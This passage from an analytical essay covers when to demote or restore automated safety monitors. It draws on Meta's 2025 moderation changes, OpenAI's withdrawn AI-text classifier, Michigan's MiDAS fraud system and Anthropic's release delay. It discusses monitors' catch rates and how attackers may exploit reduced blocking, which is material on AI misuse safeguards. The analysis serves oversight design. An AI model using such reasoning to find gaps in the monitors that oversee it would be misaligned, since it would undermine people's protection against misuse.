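Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes similar conditions for new moderation systems on Facebook and Instagram. Meta compares a system's verdicts with those of its most experienced reviewers before the system makes real decisions. It deploys the system only after the system has consistently done better than existing methods, and then keeps checking for unexpected changes.

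Before demoting a monitor, the deployer should write down the conditions for its return, while nobody has a result to defend. A reasonable rule is that the lower end of the confidence interval for precision must exceed the break-even level, and that the monitor must also catch a stated share of seeded positives. If 20 of 465 flags are correct, the lower end is 2.8%. That is high enough if a miss is as bad as 50 wrongful blocks, which puts break-even at 2.0%, but too low if a miss is as bad as 30, which puts it at 3.2%. Setting the threshold for return somewhat higher than the threshold for withdrawal keeps the monitor from being switched on and off with every new sample.

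### Covering the gap

If the monitor stops blocking, 90 more harmful requests a day reach the AI system. Human reviewers can check some of its flags, and fixed rules can block known attack strings or limit how many requests a new account may send. The deployer can also switch off the tools that would do the most damage if misused. Each measure covers only some kinds of harm, so the deployer should test them with the same seeds as the monitor.

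Labelling the demoted monitor's logged flags is also the least laborious way to measure the harm that its demotion lets through. In the running example, a random sample of 3,000 requests from the whole day would contain about three harmful ones. If reviewers instead labelled 465 of the logged flags, they would find about 20. From that sample, the deployer could estimate that between 59 and 137 harmful requests that the monitor would have blocked were getting through each day. The deployer can't make this estimate if it switches the monitor off completely.

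The measurement has to continue after the change, because attackers may notice that blocking has stopped and send more attacks. Random audits of passes should also continue.

### Meta's changes in 2025

Meta took several of these steps at once on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would concentrate on illegal and severe violations. For lesser ones, Meta would wait for someone to report a post. The filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (Zuckerberg, quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

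According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in ten of those actions may have been mistakes, excluding its response to large spam attacks. It audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them. It fed additional signals to other classifiers, raised the thresholds for removal and, in some cases, required several layers of review before removing a post.

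Meta reported that these steps halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to violating posts, stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. There were two exceptions, both on Facebook:

- Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed this to a spike in such posts in March.
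- Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this to more sharing of such posts and also to its own efforts to reduce mistakes.

These figures can't show which step worked, or how well. The number of mistakes falls whenever a company removes less, even if it drops flags at random. Meta's removals fell in a range of policy areas that quarter, so the halving could reflect better classifiers, extra review, higher thresholds or just fewer removals.

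Meta's rules also changed. SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights organisation, objects that Meta measured prevalence after January against looser standards, so the new figures aren't comparable with the old ones. A post that the new rules allow doesn't count as a violation, however much harm it does. SMEX also argues that mistakes fell largely because Meta looked for fewer violations, and that user reports find harm less reliably than automated detection does.

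Social Media Today argues that less enforcement inevitably means fewer mistakes and more harmful posts, and notes a steep drop in Meta's action against bullying. SMEX cites a warning from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, that harmful posts could stay up longer where few people report them. It also cites a report by the advocacy group GLAAD that found more harmful content aimed at LGBTQ people after January. Kayyali doubts that an average error rate of 10% to 20% describes anyone's experience, since automated moderation does worse in many languages. According to leaked Facebook documents that Kayyali cites, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Even so, Kayyali calls it "a dangerous experiment" to abandon automation entirely on such large platforms.

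The later figures are mixed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported worldwide precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

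Precision is a better measure than a count of mistakes, because it doesn't rise simply when a company removes less. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so the share of removals that were wrong has fallen much less clearly than the number of wrong removals. This comparison is rough, because the 75% figure covers the United States and the later precision figures cover the whole world. Still, it fits the critics' view that much of the improvement came from removing less.

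Violent and graphic content on Facebook, one of the two original exceptions, continued to change:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher, no figure in the summary | Efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how samples were labelled |
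| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but some of that increase comes from the change in labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, announced that the company would use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, so the latest figure may not be comparable either. The clearest evidence that reducing mistakes let more harm through comes from the second quarter of 2025, because Meta gave that as the cause and took extra measures in response.

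To learn which step worked, a deployer should make the changes one at a time, each on a randomly chosen part of the traffic. If the rules have to change at the same time, reviewers can label one sample under both the old and new rules. The difference between the two sets of labels shows how much of the change in measured harm comes from the definitions.

### OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text

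In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. It withdrew the tool less than six months later, on 20 July, because of its low accuracy. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by people.

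OpenAI had already set the threshold high to limit false alarms. It also warned that the classifier was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer when a text was very different from its training data, so users couldn't rely on high confidence to tell which flags were correct.

The verdict was also weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.26 / 0.09, or about 2.9, compared with 45 for the monitor in the running example. If AI had written one in ten of a school's essays and the same rates applied, only 24% of flagged essays would be AI-written. Acting on a flag would be justified only if the benefit of catching one AI-written essay outweighed the harm of about three false accusations, and few schools would accept that trade-off.

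OpenAI told users not to rely on the classifier as their main evidence, but it couldn't control what a teacher did with a result. A company that runs a monitor on its own service can keep it running only to log flags. With a public tool, the company has fewer ways to limit the consequences of a flag, so full withdrawal is easier to justify.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's mistake was to let a system impose severe penalties before anyone had checked how often it was right. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties, in many cases without any human involvement. The Associated Press (2017) reports that a review made public in December 2016, separate from the state Auditor General's audits, found that 93% of the determinations the program made on its own were wrong.

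The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency was reviewing about 50,000 cases involving some 40,000 people. More than 20,000 of these had been decided fully automatically. Staff had played some part in the other 28,000 or so. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of that second group and reversed 47.5% of the decisions it reviewed.

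In 72% of the reversals, the original decision was wrong because the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned money in January and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have been working while claiming. Human involvement hadn't prevented these errors, perhaps because the staff were using the same averaged wages as the program. In another 15%, the agency reversed its decision after contacting the claimant and getting new information, which it could have sought before accusing anyone.

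Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes people who lost wages, tax refunds and homes because of the system, and some who went bankrupt. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called it "completely reckless" to use a fully automated system for so long (Michigan Public, 2016).

MiDAS got 93% of its determinations wrong, making about 13 false accusations for every correct one. The monitor in the running example does worse, with 22 false alarms for every correct flag. A deployer may reasonably accept that rate if a flag leads to a refusal and the user can rephrase the request, but it would be indefensible if a flag led to a fine.

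In August 2015, the state unemployment agency demoted the program by having trained staff make the decisions it had been making automatically, though it could still pick out cases. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that an audit the following spring still found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

Demoting the program also did not help the people it had already accused. The agency was still reviewing old cases nearly two years later, and a court did not approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of those affected until January 2024. So a deployer whose monitor has suspended accounts or reported users has to review its past decisions as well as stop new ones.

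### Withholding the product instead

A deployer can also keep the monitor and hold back the product it protects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that Anthropic believes more capable models require. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

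Amodei's concern is that a filter good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, because an attacker can do more damage with a more capable model. In the terms used here, c rises while the catch rate stays the same. Amodei's explanation doesn't mention empty scores.

Withholding a product is like blocking every request, except that users can often fall back on an older model. Suppose, as before, that using the older model is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, but that it is too weak to help an attacker at all. On the running example's traffic, withholding the new model then does 10,000 units of harm a day, and releasing it behind the monitor does 2,000 + 10c, where c is the harm from one miss. Withholding is better if a miss is worse than 800 wrongful blocks. If the developer raises the monitor's catch rate from 90% to 99% without adding false alarms, only one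 harmful request a day gets through, and the threshold rises to 8,000.
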